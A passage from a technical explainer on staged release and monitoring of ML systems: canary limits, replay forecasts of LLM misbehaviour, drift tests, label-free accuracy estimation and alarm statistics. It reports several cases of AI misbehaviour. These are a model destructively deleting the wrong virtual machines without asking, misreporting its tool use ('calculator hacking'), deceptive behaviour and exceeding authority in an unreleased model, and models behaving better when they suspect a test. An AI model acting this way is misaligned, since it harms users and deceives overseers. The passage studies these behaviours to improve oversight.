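| Children's images that get a score | 1 | Software, automatically | 1 minute |
| Sick patients the new version fails to flag | 7 in 30 days | The radiologist on duty | 15 minutes |
| Urgent images that wait over an hour | 2 in a day | The radiologist on duty | 15 minutes |

The radiologist can stop the release without asking anyone, but only the manager who approved it can restart it.

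The limit of seven misses is based on about 60 sick patients passing through the canary in 30 days. If the new version misses 5% of them, as the old one does, it has a 3% chance of reaching the limit and being stopped unnecessarily. Staff can check the total every day without raising that chance, because the total never falls. But a version that misses 10% has only a 39% chance of reaching the limit. Lowering the limit to five would catch this version 73% of the time, but would also stop 18% of versions that are as good as the old one. A replay of 1,000 sick patients from the archive is a much better test, since a 5% miss rate would produce about 50 misses and a 10% rate about 100.

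To allow a quick switch back, the old version must stay installed and still be able to read current files. Staff should practise the switch before release. When they switch back, they should rescore any images that are still waiting. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to restore the earlier GPT-4o. If a full release of the X-ray model caused 10 serious failures a day, the same delay would allow about 10 more. Restoring the old version of an AI agent doesn't bring back files that the new one deleted.

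A release can also stop before any customer sees the model. OpenAI cancelled the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and a tendency to exceed its authority, according to Rai's *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026). OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra in stages. Its own staff had restricted use of the model first, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report OpenAI published with the model. A limited set of organisations then got access, followed within days by paying ChatGPT users, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026).

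### Replaying conversations with a new language model

Replay is also useful for language models because real users' messages contain fewer signs of a test. OpenAI published early work on such "production evaluations" in December 2025. In June 2026, a larger study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured how well replay predicts a model's behaviour after release.

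The researchers took conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or lying about the use of tools. The share of bad replies was their forecast of how often the new model would misbehave after release. Once it was released, they applied the same checks to its real conversations. In all, they used about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5 models, from August 2025 to March 2026.

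They compared replay with two simpler methods. In one, they used a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In the other, they assumed that the new model would misbehave as often as the last one. The first two rows of the table cover only forbidden content across three releases, while the other rows cover all 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4.

| Test | Replay | Alternative |
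|---|---|---|
| Predicted the direction of 13 large changes (at least 1.5-fold) | 12 right | Difficult prompts: 7 right |
| Predicted the direction of 14 smaller changes | 8 right | Difficult prompts: 9 right |
| Closer to the real rate, for 11 kinds with large changes | 8 | Last model's rate: 3 |
| Closer to the real rate, for 9 kinds with smaller changes | 3 | Last model's rate: 6 |

Over all 20 kinds, replay was no more accurate than assuming that nothing would change. It was clearly better when behaviour changed a lot, and those changes matter most for a release decision. But developers learn which changes were large only after release.

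OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 15 or 7. The worst GPT-5.4 forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The previous model's rate of 11 per 100,000 would have been a more accurate forecast.

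Williams and colleagues registered a set of forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before its release, and replaced it on April 20 after improving the simulation. The model was already in use by then, though nobody on the team had looked at the results. Neither set of forecasts was better than the previous model's rates by more than chance could explain.

To find the source of the errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. A perfect simulation would reproduce the real rates, so any gap beyond random noise had to come from flaws in the simulation. These flaws accounted for most of the largest errors, and without them the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspected that the main cause was that they had generated the replies with different software from the live service, and they have since corrected this.

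Improving the simulation can make old forecasts impossible to check. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that the company could not fairly compare its GPT-5.5 forecasts with later behaviour because the process had changed too much. Developers can avoid this by keeping the old measuring process and running it once more after release.

Replay also misses rare behaviour. OpenAI puts the limit in these experiments at about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of 1 million. Replay may reveal more common misbehaviour that nobody had listed. An automated search of replayed conversations would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but this is only one example, and the researchers ran the search after the release.

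### Privacy and the age of the traffic

Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, after software had removed identifying details. They excluded temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from other companies' software. The forecasts therefore apply best to the users whose conversations were included. They would give a hospital that built its own product on GPT-5.4 little evidence about its patients' questions.

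Traffic also goes out of date as people find new uses for a model. The rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more while a single model was in use than between successive models. Changes to the models' standing instructions may explain some of this variation, but it still suggests using the most recent conversations available.

Outside researchers usually can't get recent conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used WildChat to forecast failure rates. WildChat is a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to its release. The forecasts were usually within a factor of about three of the real rate, and 95% were within a factor of 11. They were much less accurate for failures related to tools and longer tasks, which are rare in WildChat's mostly short chats. Williams and colleagues found an average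 error of a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with OpenAI's recent traffic.

### Replaying an agent's work

To keep an agent from doing real damage during a replay, Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the agent's tool responses, using about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's staff. They showed a judge model a real and a simulated run of the same task. At first, the judge identified the simulated run as the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulating model had the original run, the code as it was at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to online services.

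Such a replay predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take severe unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI found increases of similar size when its staff used the model. In one case, a user had authorised the model to delete three virtual machines. The model couldn't find them, so it ran a destructive clean-up on three others without asking.

The forecast for GPT-6 Astra was more favourable. In replays of 54,218 tasks, OpenAI counted 34 severe actions, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. That difference is too large to be chance, but Astra may have behaved better because it suspected a test. Its written reasoning showed signs of suspicion in 9.6% of replays, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original work, which several models had done. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model showed such signs, Astra still had 57% fewer severe actions than Sol. This is reassuring,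 although it can't rule out suspicions that a model doesn't write down.

Earlier results were better. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests, it labeled 5.1% of replayed chats and 5.4% of real ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of conventional tests. Those were ordinary chats, which are easier to reproduce than an agent's work, and newer models may also be more likely to classify inputs as tests. According to OpenAI's report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of test awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Developers therefore need to repeat this check for each new model and each kind of work.

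## Monitoring when the correct answers are not known

Once the new X-ray model is in full use, the hospital may have to wait weeks for a patient's final diagnosis, and some patients never get one. In the meantime, it can monitor the images, the scores and the software that handles them. This monitoring can reveal a broken file format within minutes, but it gives only indirect evidence of whether the scores are right.

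### Data checks

The simplest monitors compare incoming data with written rules. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) lists what to check before data reach a model. The data should have the expected fields and formats (the schema), be complete and recent, and go through the same processing as the training data.

| Check | Rule | Fault it could find |
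|---|---|---|
| Schema | Every file states whether black is the lowest or highest value | A scanner update renames the field |
| Missing values | At most 1% of files lack a date of birth | A registration form stops asking for it |
| Range | Ages are between 0 and 120 years | A clinic sends ages in months |
| Freshness | The newest image is under 10 minutes old | A server stops sending images |
| Training and live use | 20 stored images get the same scores as before | The live software ignores inverted greyscale |

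For the last check, the hospital sends the same 20 images through the live system every hour. If an image's score changes, the software or the model has changed. The check would also expose a server running an old version of the model, but it can't detect changes in the patients.

A wrong value can still satisfy every rule. If the registration software fills in missing dates of birth with January 1, 1980, a child whose date is missing passes the age check as an adult. Counting the most common values would reveal a sudden rise in patients with that date of birth.

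Engineers may not know how to respond even when an alarm is correct. Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025), in *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, describe a website whose logs suddenly show fewer page visits by younger users. If a marketing campaign for older shoppers has temporarily skewed the traffic, the company should wait for the campaign to end. If a competitor's sale has changed how younger people shop, the company should retrain its model. If a change in the data format has corrupted the logs, it should repair them. To tell these cases apart, engineers need records of campaigns and software errors as well as the statistics.

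### Three tests for distribution shift

Many changes don't break any rule. If new scanners make every image slightly brighter, each image is still within the allowed range. The hospital can detect this by comparing a recent sample of images with an older one.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares one number per image, such as average brightness. F(z) is the share of images with a value of z or less, and the test finds the largest gap between the old and new shares:

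KS = max over z of |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|

The population stability index (PSI) divides the values into bands and compares the old share aᵢ with the new share bᵢ in each:

PSI = Σᵢ (bᵢ − aᵢ) × log(bᵢ ÷ aᵢ)

Here is an invented example with four bands of brightness.

| Band | Old share | New share | Gap between running totals | PSI term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darkest | 25% | 15% | 10 points | 0.051 |
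| Dark | 25% | 20% | 15 points | 0.011 |
| Bright | 25% | 30% | 10 points | 0.009 |
| Brightest | 25% | 35% | 0 points | 0.034 |

The KS value is 0.15 and the PSI is 0.105. (An exact KS test checks every brightness, not just the edges of the bands, so it might find a larger gap.)

Whether a gap of 0.15 is statistically significant depends on the number of images. At the usual 5% level, the gap must exceed about 0.19 with 100 images in each sample but only about 0.02 with 10,000, so a busy hospital will get alarms for trivial changes. PSI users usually apply fixed limits instead, treating values below 0.1 as stable and values above 0.25 as a large change. These rules of thumb work badly for small samples. With ten bands and 100 images in each sample, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.18.

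Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares many features at once. It starts from a measure of similarity between two images, which is 1 if their features are identical and close to 0 if they are very different:

κ(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² ÷ σ)

MMD² = average κ(old, old′) + average κ(new, new′) − 2 × average κ(old, new)

If nothing has changed, an old image is about as similar to a new image as to another old one, and the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is close to zero. To judge whether a result is significant, testers pool the two samples, split them at random and recalculate MMD, perhaps 999 times, then compare the original result with the recalculated ones. MMD can also detect a change in how features are related. For example, if dark images used to come mostly from portable scanners and now come mostly from fixed ones, the distributions of brightness and scanner type could each be unchanged,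 and separate tests of each would miss the change.

None of these tests is good at finding rare cases. If the number of children's X-rays doubled from 10 to 20 a day, the cumulative distribution of brightness would shift by at most 0.1 percentage points. To detect that, a KS test would need about 3.7 million images in each sample, which is a year's traffic. A count of patients under 18 would make the change obvious within days.

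### Shift without harm

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) ran an early large comparison of such tests. They altered sets of handwritten digits and small photographs by adding noise, rotating images or removing examples of one class, then checked which tests detected the change. Separate KS tests on several features did about as well as MMD, even with a stricter significance level to allow for the number of tests. The classifier's output probabilities were the best features. With these, KS tests detected 47% of the shifts using 100 images and 79% using 10,000. They detected just over half of the large shifts with 20 images, but needed 10,000 to detect the same share of small shifts.

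Some of the detected shifts were harmless. In one case, the old data showed objects from one side and the new data showed them from the other, but the classifier was as accurate as before. The standard training and test sets of handwritten digits also differed significantly, apparently because people had written their sixes at slightly different angles.

Rabanser and colleagues trained a second classifier to tell old images from new ones, to help sort harmful shifts from harmless ones. They then obtained labels for the images it scored as most typical of the new data and checked the original model's predictions against them. The hospital could do this by having a radiologist label a few dozen images. Because these are the images that changed most, the check may exaggerate the harm to the whole stream.

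Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, ran similar tests on 239,235 chest X-rays taken in a Canadian hospital network between 2016 and 2020. Their model was built to detect 14 findings. They applied MMD to features of the images, to the model's outputs, and to both together. To check for a change at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, they compared samples of 500 images from different months. The combined test detected the change, with some delay, while the model's average AUROC stayed about the same.

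The pandemic may still have harmed the system's performance. COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings, so failing to recognise it could not lower the AUROC. The labels also came from software that read radiologists' reports, and a new disease could change how radiologists write them. When Kore and colleagues simulated other changes, averages over all 14 findings moved by less than 3% even when the scores for individual findings changed more.

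They also varied the mix of patients. With 4,000 images per sample, the combined test detected the change when extra patients aged 18 to 35 made up 5% of the new sample, but extra patients aged 65 or over had to make up 30%. They could not explain the difference. The test detected an extra 40% of men in samples of 4,000 images, but in samples of 500 it never raised an alarm, however many men they added. The hypothetical hospital collects 4,000 images in about ten hours, while a clinic that takes 50 a day would need 80 days.

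A 2026 experiment shows why an alarm need not mean harm. The last layer of a typical image classifier computes its outputs as z = Wh + b, where h is a list of internal features, so any change δ to the features with Wδ = 0 leaves every output the same. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, made such changes in two public chest X-ray models. Each model had 1,024 features and 18 outputs, which left more than 1,000 independent directions to choose from. In all six trials, MMD raised an alarm when applied to the features but not when applied to the outputs, which had not changed.

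Badea and colleagues then altered the images themselves in 30 ways, such as blurring or rotating them. The feature monitor raised an alarm for 97% of these conditions and the output monitor for 52%. Some alterations barely affected the models' performance, so these percentages don't measure how well the monitors detect harm. The best signal also depended on which harm was measured. The average change in predicted probabilities closely tracked how much less accurate those probabilities became, but it was a poor guide to the loss of AUROC. The models were mediocre, with AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.71, and the alterations were artificial, so the ranking of signals may not carry over to a hospital. But the result for changes with Wδ = 0 follows from algebra, so it holds for any such model.

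Some shift alarms coincide with a drop in model performance. In *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support*, a KS test on a second model's outputs detected a switch to X-ray equipment from another manufacturer, and the tube-position model's AUROC also fell. A shift alarm is therefore a good reason to label some images, but it is weak evidence that the model has got worse.

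### Harm without shift

The opposite mistake, missing a real failure, is more dangerous. If concept shift changes the correct diagnoses but not the images, the tests described so far can't detect it. The model's outputs don't show the change either, because the model still gives the same image the same score.

*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) gives the general argument. Any monitor without labels computes some function T(x) of the inputs, so if the distribution of x has not changed, the distribution of T(x) has not changed either, even if the correct answers have. When only the correct answers changed in the paper's simulations, none of its indirect measures moved.

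Fraud gives a reason to expect such cases. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes attackers who change their methods without changing the overall pattern of inputs. Hospital patients aren't trying to evade detection, and a new disease will often change the images as well, as COVID-19 did in Canada. But the change in the images may be too small to notice, or may come only after many patients have received wrong scores.

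### Estimating accuracy without labels

Shift tests measure how much the data have changed, while another group of methods tries to estimate the model's accuracy directly. The simplest uses the model's confidence. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that it is right about 90% of the time when it reports a confidence of 0.9. If a calibrated model reports 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 for three images, its expected accuracy is

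(0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6) ÷ 3 = 77%

If the correct answers to those images later change, the confidences and the 77% stay the same, even if the model is now wrong on all three.

Models are also often overconfident on unfamiliar data, and several methods try to correct for this. In *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021), Guillory, Shankar and colleagues estimate the new accuracy by subtracting the fall in average confidence from the old accuracy. If accuracy was 95% and average confidence has fallen from 97% to 94%, the new estimate is 92%. They found this much more reliable than predicting accuracy from MMD or other distances between datasets.

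Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues use a threshold instead in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022). They choose a confidence level t so that the share of old, labelled images above t equals the model's accuracy on those images. The estimated accuracy on new data is the share of new images above the same t. If t is 0.7, and 95% of the hospital's old images and 91% of its new ones are above it, the estimated accuracy on the new images is 91%.

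The table gives the average error, in percentage points, of three methods. "Two models" means training the same model twice and using the rate at which the copies disagree as the estimated error rate.

| New data | Average confidence | Two models | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs from new collections | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Living things, familiar kinds | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
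| Living things, unfamiliar kinds | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |

The threshold method is clearly the best here, but its estimates are poor when the new data contain unfamiliar kinds of a known class. Estimates with an average error of 11 percentage points would be useless to a hospital whose model is wrong on 5% of images.

Another approach reweights old errors, as in the earlier importance sampling example. Suppose the hypothetical model is wrong on 10% of portable-scanner images and 3.75% of the rest. When portable scanners produce 20% of the images, the overall error rate is 5%. If their share rises to 50%, the estimated error rate is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 3.75% = 6.9%. The estimate is right only if the error rate for each kind of scanner has stayed the same.

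PAPE combines weights and confidences. As Kivimäki (2025) explains in *Confidence-based monitoring*, it trains a classifier h to estimate the chance that a case comes from the new data. With equal numbers of old and new cases, each old case gets the weight

w(x) = h(x) ÷ (1 − h(x))

*Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2025) describes PAPE, a method designed for tabular data with two possible answers, not for images. PAPE gives more weight to old cases that resemble the new data, using a classifier that estimates how likely each case is to be new. An old case with an 80% estimated probability of being new gets a weight of 4. PAPE uses the weighted cases to recalibrate the model's confidences, then estimates performance on the new data from the corrected confidences. In over 900 combinations of models and US census data, it estimated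 accuracy, F1 and AUROC better than the other methods tested.

Accuracy is also the wrong measure for many hospitals, because missed patients and false alarms matter separately. *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts* (Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues, 2025) extended these methods to chest X-rays. The expected number of missed patients is the sum of the model's disease probabilities for all unflagged images. In the earlier example with 200 sick patients a day, the invented model leaves 9,320 images unflagged and misses 10 patients, so the average probability among those images should be 0.11%. If the average is 0.21% instead, the estimate nearly doubles to about 20, even though an error of a tenth of a percentage point would be hard to notice in a calibration test.

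### Why every estimate needs an assumption

Garg and colleagues proved that no method can estimate accuracy correctly under every kind of shift. Without further assumptions, accuracy on new data can be calculated only if the old labelled data and the new inputs uniquely determine P(y given x) in the new data. Otherwise, the same information can be consistent with two different true accuracies. A method would return the same estimate in both cases, so it would be wrong in at least one.

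Suppose the hospital monitors only the number of flags, which rises from 680 to 1,400 a day. The rise could come from label shift, as in the earlier example of a winter with more pneumonia, with the model still wrong on 5% of sick patients and 5% of healthy ones. It could also come from covariate shift, where the hospital gets more images of the kinds that the model flags, but a flagged image is no more likely than before to show disease.

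| Explanation | Sick patients missed | Healthy patients flagged | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | 50 | 450 | 5% |
| Covariate shift | 9 | 1,009 | 10.2% |

More unlabelled images would make the count of flags more precise but would not show which row is true. Knowing that it is winter and that nearby hospitals have a pneumonia outbreak would help, and so would diagnosing a random sample of flagged patients. About 28% of them would be sick under covariate shift and 68% under label shift, so 50 diagnoses would normally be enough to tell which shift had occurred.

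*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that most methods assume a single source of change, although a new population and a data fault can arrive together. For example, a newly added hospital could have both sicker patients and a scanner that inverts the greyscale of its images. Data checks should come before accuracy estimates, because a broken file can make any such estimate meaningless.

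### D3M

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, ask the narrower question of whether performance has fallen. Many models can fit the same training data equally well. If they also agree on the new data, the evidence from the training data probably still applies. If they disagree, some must be wrong, possibly including the model in use. Their method, D3M, has three steps.

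1. **Train.** The last layer of the network learns a range of plausible outputs for each image instead of a single set. The average over this range gives the model's normal prediction.
2. **Calibrate.** The monitor takes a batch of m old images that were not used in training and draws K alternative sets of predictions. For each set k, it calculates the share that differ from the normal predictions, then keeps the largest share: φ = max over k of (number of differing predictions ÷ m). It repeats this for many batches to learn which values of φ are normal.
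3. **Monitor.** It calculates φ in the same way for a batch of new images. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, it raises an alarm if φ is higher than in 90% of the old batches.

Suppose the hospital uses batches of 50 images and 90% of the old batches have a φ of 12% or less. If one alternative set of predictions for a new batch differs on 9 images, φ is 18%, so the monitor raises an alarm. The monitor needs neither diagnoses nor the original training images, which helps if privacy rules prevent the hospital from keeping those images.

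Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three changes known to make models worse. The table gives the share of tests, run on batches of 50, in which each method raised an alarm.

| Method | Heart disease records | Small photographs | Tissue slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift test on model outputs | 46% | 12% | 87% |
| Classifier that separates old from new | 98% | 4% | 59% |
| Detectron | 82% | 83% | 96% |
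| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |

Detectron, an earlier method, also relies on disagreement, but it needs the training data and must adjust a model for each check. D3M needs less computation and does nearly as well on two of the three datasets. Its results on the heart disease data were erratic, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points between runs, and it raised an alarm less often with 20 records than with 10.

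The more useful test for a hospital used models that predicted death within 14 days from the records of general medical patients. A model trained on data from before 2018 lost little accuracy in later years, and D3M rarely raised an alarm. When a model trained on patients aged 18 to 52 was used on increasing numbers of older patients, its performance fell, and D3M and the other methods detected the change.

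The mathematical guarantees apply to an idealised version of D3M that has two possible answers and searches every model that fits the old data well. The real method only samples from a range of models. If the correct answer for each input stays the same, the idealised version keeps false alarms close to the chosen rate when a shift does no harm. It also detects a harmful shift with high probability if the greatest possible disagreement has risen and the batch is large enough. If that disagreement hasn't risen, it may detect harmful shifts only about as often as it raises false alarms.

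Agreement between D3M's alternatives can also be misleading in practice, because they share all their features and differ only in the last layer. If those features mostly reflect chest drains, the alternatives may all miss a collapsed lung in a patient without a drain. A hospital that buys a finished model would also need the supplier to add the special last layer. D3M can't replace the age check, because a few children's X-rays would hardly affect φ for a random batch.

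### Grading generated text

A chatbot's replies have no fixed list of right answers, but they can be checked in more ways than a single score can. Some checks need only ordinary software, such as counting empty replies or looking for Thai characters in answers to English questions. Naveed and colleagues also suggest monitoring other qualities, including correctness, relevance, toxicity and whether the reply follows company policy. If a chatbot looks up documents before answering, they recommend checking the search separately from the reply, since a wrong answer could come from either.

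Developers often have another language model grade these qualities. The grader receives the conversation and a written standard, such as "the reply must not advise a patient to stop a prescribed medicine", and returns a pass or a fail. Suppose a hospital chatbot writes 10,000 replies a day and 1% break this rule. If the grader catches 80% of the bad replies and wrongly fails 2% of the good ones, it fails 278 replies, of which 80 are bad and 198 are good. The apparent failure rate is 2.8%, almost three times the true rate, and 71% of the failed replies are good.

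The grader's error would matter less if it were constant, because the hospital could still follow the trend. But a new version of the chatbot may give the same bad advice in more careful language. If the grader now catches only 60% of that advice, the number of failed replies drops to 258 and the chatbot seems to have improved. If the grader makes the same mistake about a drug as the chatbot, it will pass that mistake every time.

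A few human judgements can correct the estimate. The method in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) amounts to this:

corrected rate = people's rate on checked replies + η × (grader's rate on all replies − grader's rate on checked replies)

Suppose staff check 500 random replies for a more common problem, unclear instructions, and find it in 20% of them. The grader flags 25% of the same 500 replies and 24% of all 10,000. With η = 1, the corrected rate is 20% + (24% − 25%) = 19%. If staff and the grader disagree on 45 of the 500 replies, the margin of error is about 2.7 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for the human checks alone.

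The gain depends on the grader and the problem. For the dangerous advice, the grader makes more than twice as many mistakes as there are bad replies, so using it with η = 1 would make the estimate less precise than the human checks alone. Lowering η reduces the grader's influence. The grader can still help choose which replies staff should read, because 29% of the replies it marks as bad are actually bad, compared with 1% of all replies.

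### Clustering conversations

A grader checks only for problems that someone has described. To find other problems, developers can group similar conversations. One model turns each conversation into a list of numbers, so that conversations on similar subjects have similar lists. A program groups the lists, another model writes a short description of each group, and staff track the size of each group over time. If patients begin asking the hospital chatbot about a recalled heart drug, a new group may appear before anyone has written a rule about the drug.

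When a cluster of similar inputs grows, use of the system has changed, but the system isn't necessarily failing. For example, clustering could show that people increasingly use ChatGPT for personal advice without showing whether the advice is good. Grading a random sample from each cluster would help assess quality, and could also reveal clusters where the system does poorly even though its average grade is good.

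The descriptions also need checking. Madras and colleagues found that language models often report patterns that aren't there, so staff should test each suspected pattern on new conversations. Rare problems may never form a group of their own. Privacy rules may also prevent staff from reading the conversations. Naveed and colleagues found that most of the evidence on monitoring generative AI comes from practitioners and vendors, so claims about how well these tools work deserve caution.

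### Checking an agent's actions

An AI agent can reach the right result in the wrong way. Naveed and colleagues give examples that may not be visible in the final reply, such as repeating steps, using tools unnecessarily or completing a task through an unsafe action. A monitor therefore needs a record of every action, in order, with its inputs and results.

Fixed rules can check much of this record. For an agent that books hospital appointments, these might be some of them:

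- It must not make the same request more than three times in a row.
- It must confirm a patient's identity before opening the record.
- It may cancel only appointments that the patient has named.
- Its final message may report a booking only if the booking system has confirmed it.

A rule like the third could have caught the OpenAI model that cleaned up the wrong virtual machines. A program could have compared the names in the user's request with those in the command. If it had done so before the command ran, it could also have stopped the clean-up.

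A rule covers only the actions its author expected. An agent barred from the delete command might write a short program that deletes the same files. A language model that reads the whole record is more likely to detect this, but it will also make mistakes, which add up over long tasks. If it checks each of 50 steps separately and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, it will flag about 40% of harmless tasks. Even at 0.1% per step, it will flag about 5% of them. It is better to use fixed rules for irreversible actions and use the model to choose which of the remaining records a person should read.

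## Monitoring outcomes and setting alarms

No method can estimate accuracy under every kind of shift without labels, so the hospital needs some confirmed diagnoses from after the release. It also has to decide how many wrong answers should raise an alarm. A limit that is too low will cause so many false alarms that staff stop looking at them, but one that is too high could let the model do harm for weeks before anyone notices.

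### Three sources of labels

The most reliable label for an X-ray is often a later finding from a CT scan, a biopsy or a return visit. If a diagnosis takes 30 days and the model gets worse on June 1, the diagnoses that arrive in June are for images from May, before the model got worse. The first diagnoses to arrive are also unrepresentative, because a collapsed lung may be obvious within the hour, while a slow-growing tumour can take months to confirm. A fair comparison between months uses labels of the same age, such as the diagnoses known 30 days after each scan.

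The model also influences which patients doctors check more thoroughly. On an ordinary day, the invented model flags 190 sick patients and 490 healthy ones, and misses 10 sick patients among the 9,320 it doesn't flag. If every flagged patient gets a CT scan but only one in 100 of the others does, scans over 100 days will confirm 19,000 sick patients the model flagged and find 10 it missed. The miss rate will appear to be 0.05% when it is really 5%. The hospital can correct this by counting each of the 10 as 100, but only if it chose which unflagged patients to scan at random, rather than because they looked ill.

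When a model predicts a future event, treatment can also prevent that event and make a correct prediction look like a false alarm. Suppose a model flags 100 patients as likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and 40 of them would do so without treatment. Early antibiotics prevent 15 of these cases. The records then show 25 correct flags and 75 false alarms, so the model looks less accurate because its flags led to effective treatment. Naveed and colleagues list such corrective action as one reason labels go missing. A new model trained on these records would learn to classify the 15 patients as safe. The X-ray model mostly avoids this problem because treatment can't change whether pneumonia was present when the image was taken.

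Expert review of a random sample avoids most of the delay and selection bias, but reviewers make mistakes too. If the model is wrong on 5% of images and a reviewer independently misreads 2%, they will disagree on 6.8% of images (5% × 98% + 95% × 2%). An unchanged model could therefore seem worse after release if two radiologists labelled the images before release and only one does so afterwards. The hospital needs to use the same labelling procedure before and after release.

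User reports are easy to collect, but they are a poor measure of how often a system fails. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report also known as AI 800-4, describes a concern that people will ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. Others may not know that they can report a problem. The number of reports can also change for unrelated reasons, such as a bigger feedback button. Reports are more useful for discovering unexpected failures. For example, complaints about Claude in August 2025 eventually led to the discovery of such failures.

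### How many labels an alarm needs

Suppose the hospital wants to notice if the error rate rises from 5% to 8%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of catching a real rise. With p₀ as the old rate and p₁ as the new one, the number of labels is approximately

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₁ − p₀)]² = 383

The 1.645 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The alarm goes off at 27 errors in 383 images. An unchanged model would make about 19 errors, and one with an 8% error rate would make about 31.

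If radiologists review 100 random images a day, collecting 383 labels takes about four days. In that time, the model makes about 1,150 more errors than it would have at the old rate.

Those 383 images include only about eight sick patients, so the test provides little information about missed disease. To detect a rise in the miss rate from 5% to 8%, the hospital needs 383 sick patients. Because sick patients make up only 2% of traffic, finding that many by random sampling would take about 19,000 images, or more than six months of reviews. Later diagnoses would provide enough sick patients in two days, but they are subject to the delay and selection already described.

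### The cost of repeated tests

A 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single test. If the hospital repeats the test every day on fresh images and the model never changes, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰ = 79%. The hospital could reduce the daily rate to 5% ÷ 30, or 0.17%, but would then need about 840 labels a day instead of 383.

Adding each day's labels to the old ones and retesting the whole set still pushes the chance of a false alarm above the intended rate. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated an ordinary test designed to have a 10% false-alarm rate. The rate held when they tested each set of data once, but the chance of at least one false alarm quickly rose above 10% when they kept testing as the data grew.

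Testing many features at once also produces more false alarms. A monitor that tests 200 features of the data every day at the 1% level raises two false alarms a day on average. If a real fault occurs once every 50 days, staff will investigate about 100 false alarms for each real fault. Testing at the 0.01% level would reduce this to about one, but the monitor would miss smaller changes. Related features, such as brightness and contrast, also tend to raise alarms together, so a dozen alarms may come in one morning after a week with very few.

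### Tests that stay valid at every look

Sequential tests allow staff to check after every label without increasing the false-alarm rate. One simple version keeps a running total that starts at 1. After each label, the hospital multiplies the total by

1 + λ × (x − 0.05)

where x is 1 if the model was wrong and 0 if it was right. With λ = 1, an error multiplies the total by 1.95 and a correct answer multiplies it by 0.95. The alarm goes off if the total reaches 20.

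At an error rate of 5%, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 1.95 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 1, so the total stays at 1 on average, like a gambler's money in a fair game. Suppose 100 hospitals each run this test on an unchanged model and stop if their total reaches 20. Their totals add up to 100 on average. Five hospitals with 20 each would account for all of that, so on average no more than five can ever reach the limit. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 1 in 20, however long the test runs.

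If the error rate rises to 8%, the logarithm of the total grows by an average of 0.08 × log 1.95 + 0.92 × log 0.95 = 0.0062 per label. The total reaches 20 when its logarithm has grown by log 20 = 3.00, which takes roughly 480 labels. The table shows the same calculation for larger rises, for a hospital that reviews 100 of its 10,000 images a day.

| New error rate | Labels until the alarm | Time | Extra errors by then |
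|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 480 | 4.8 days | 1,440 |
| 10% | 145 | 1.5 days | 730 |
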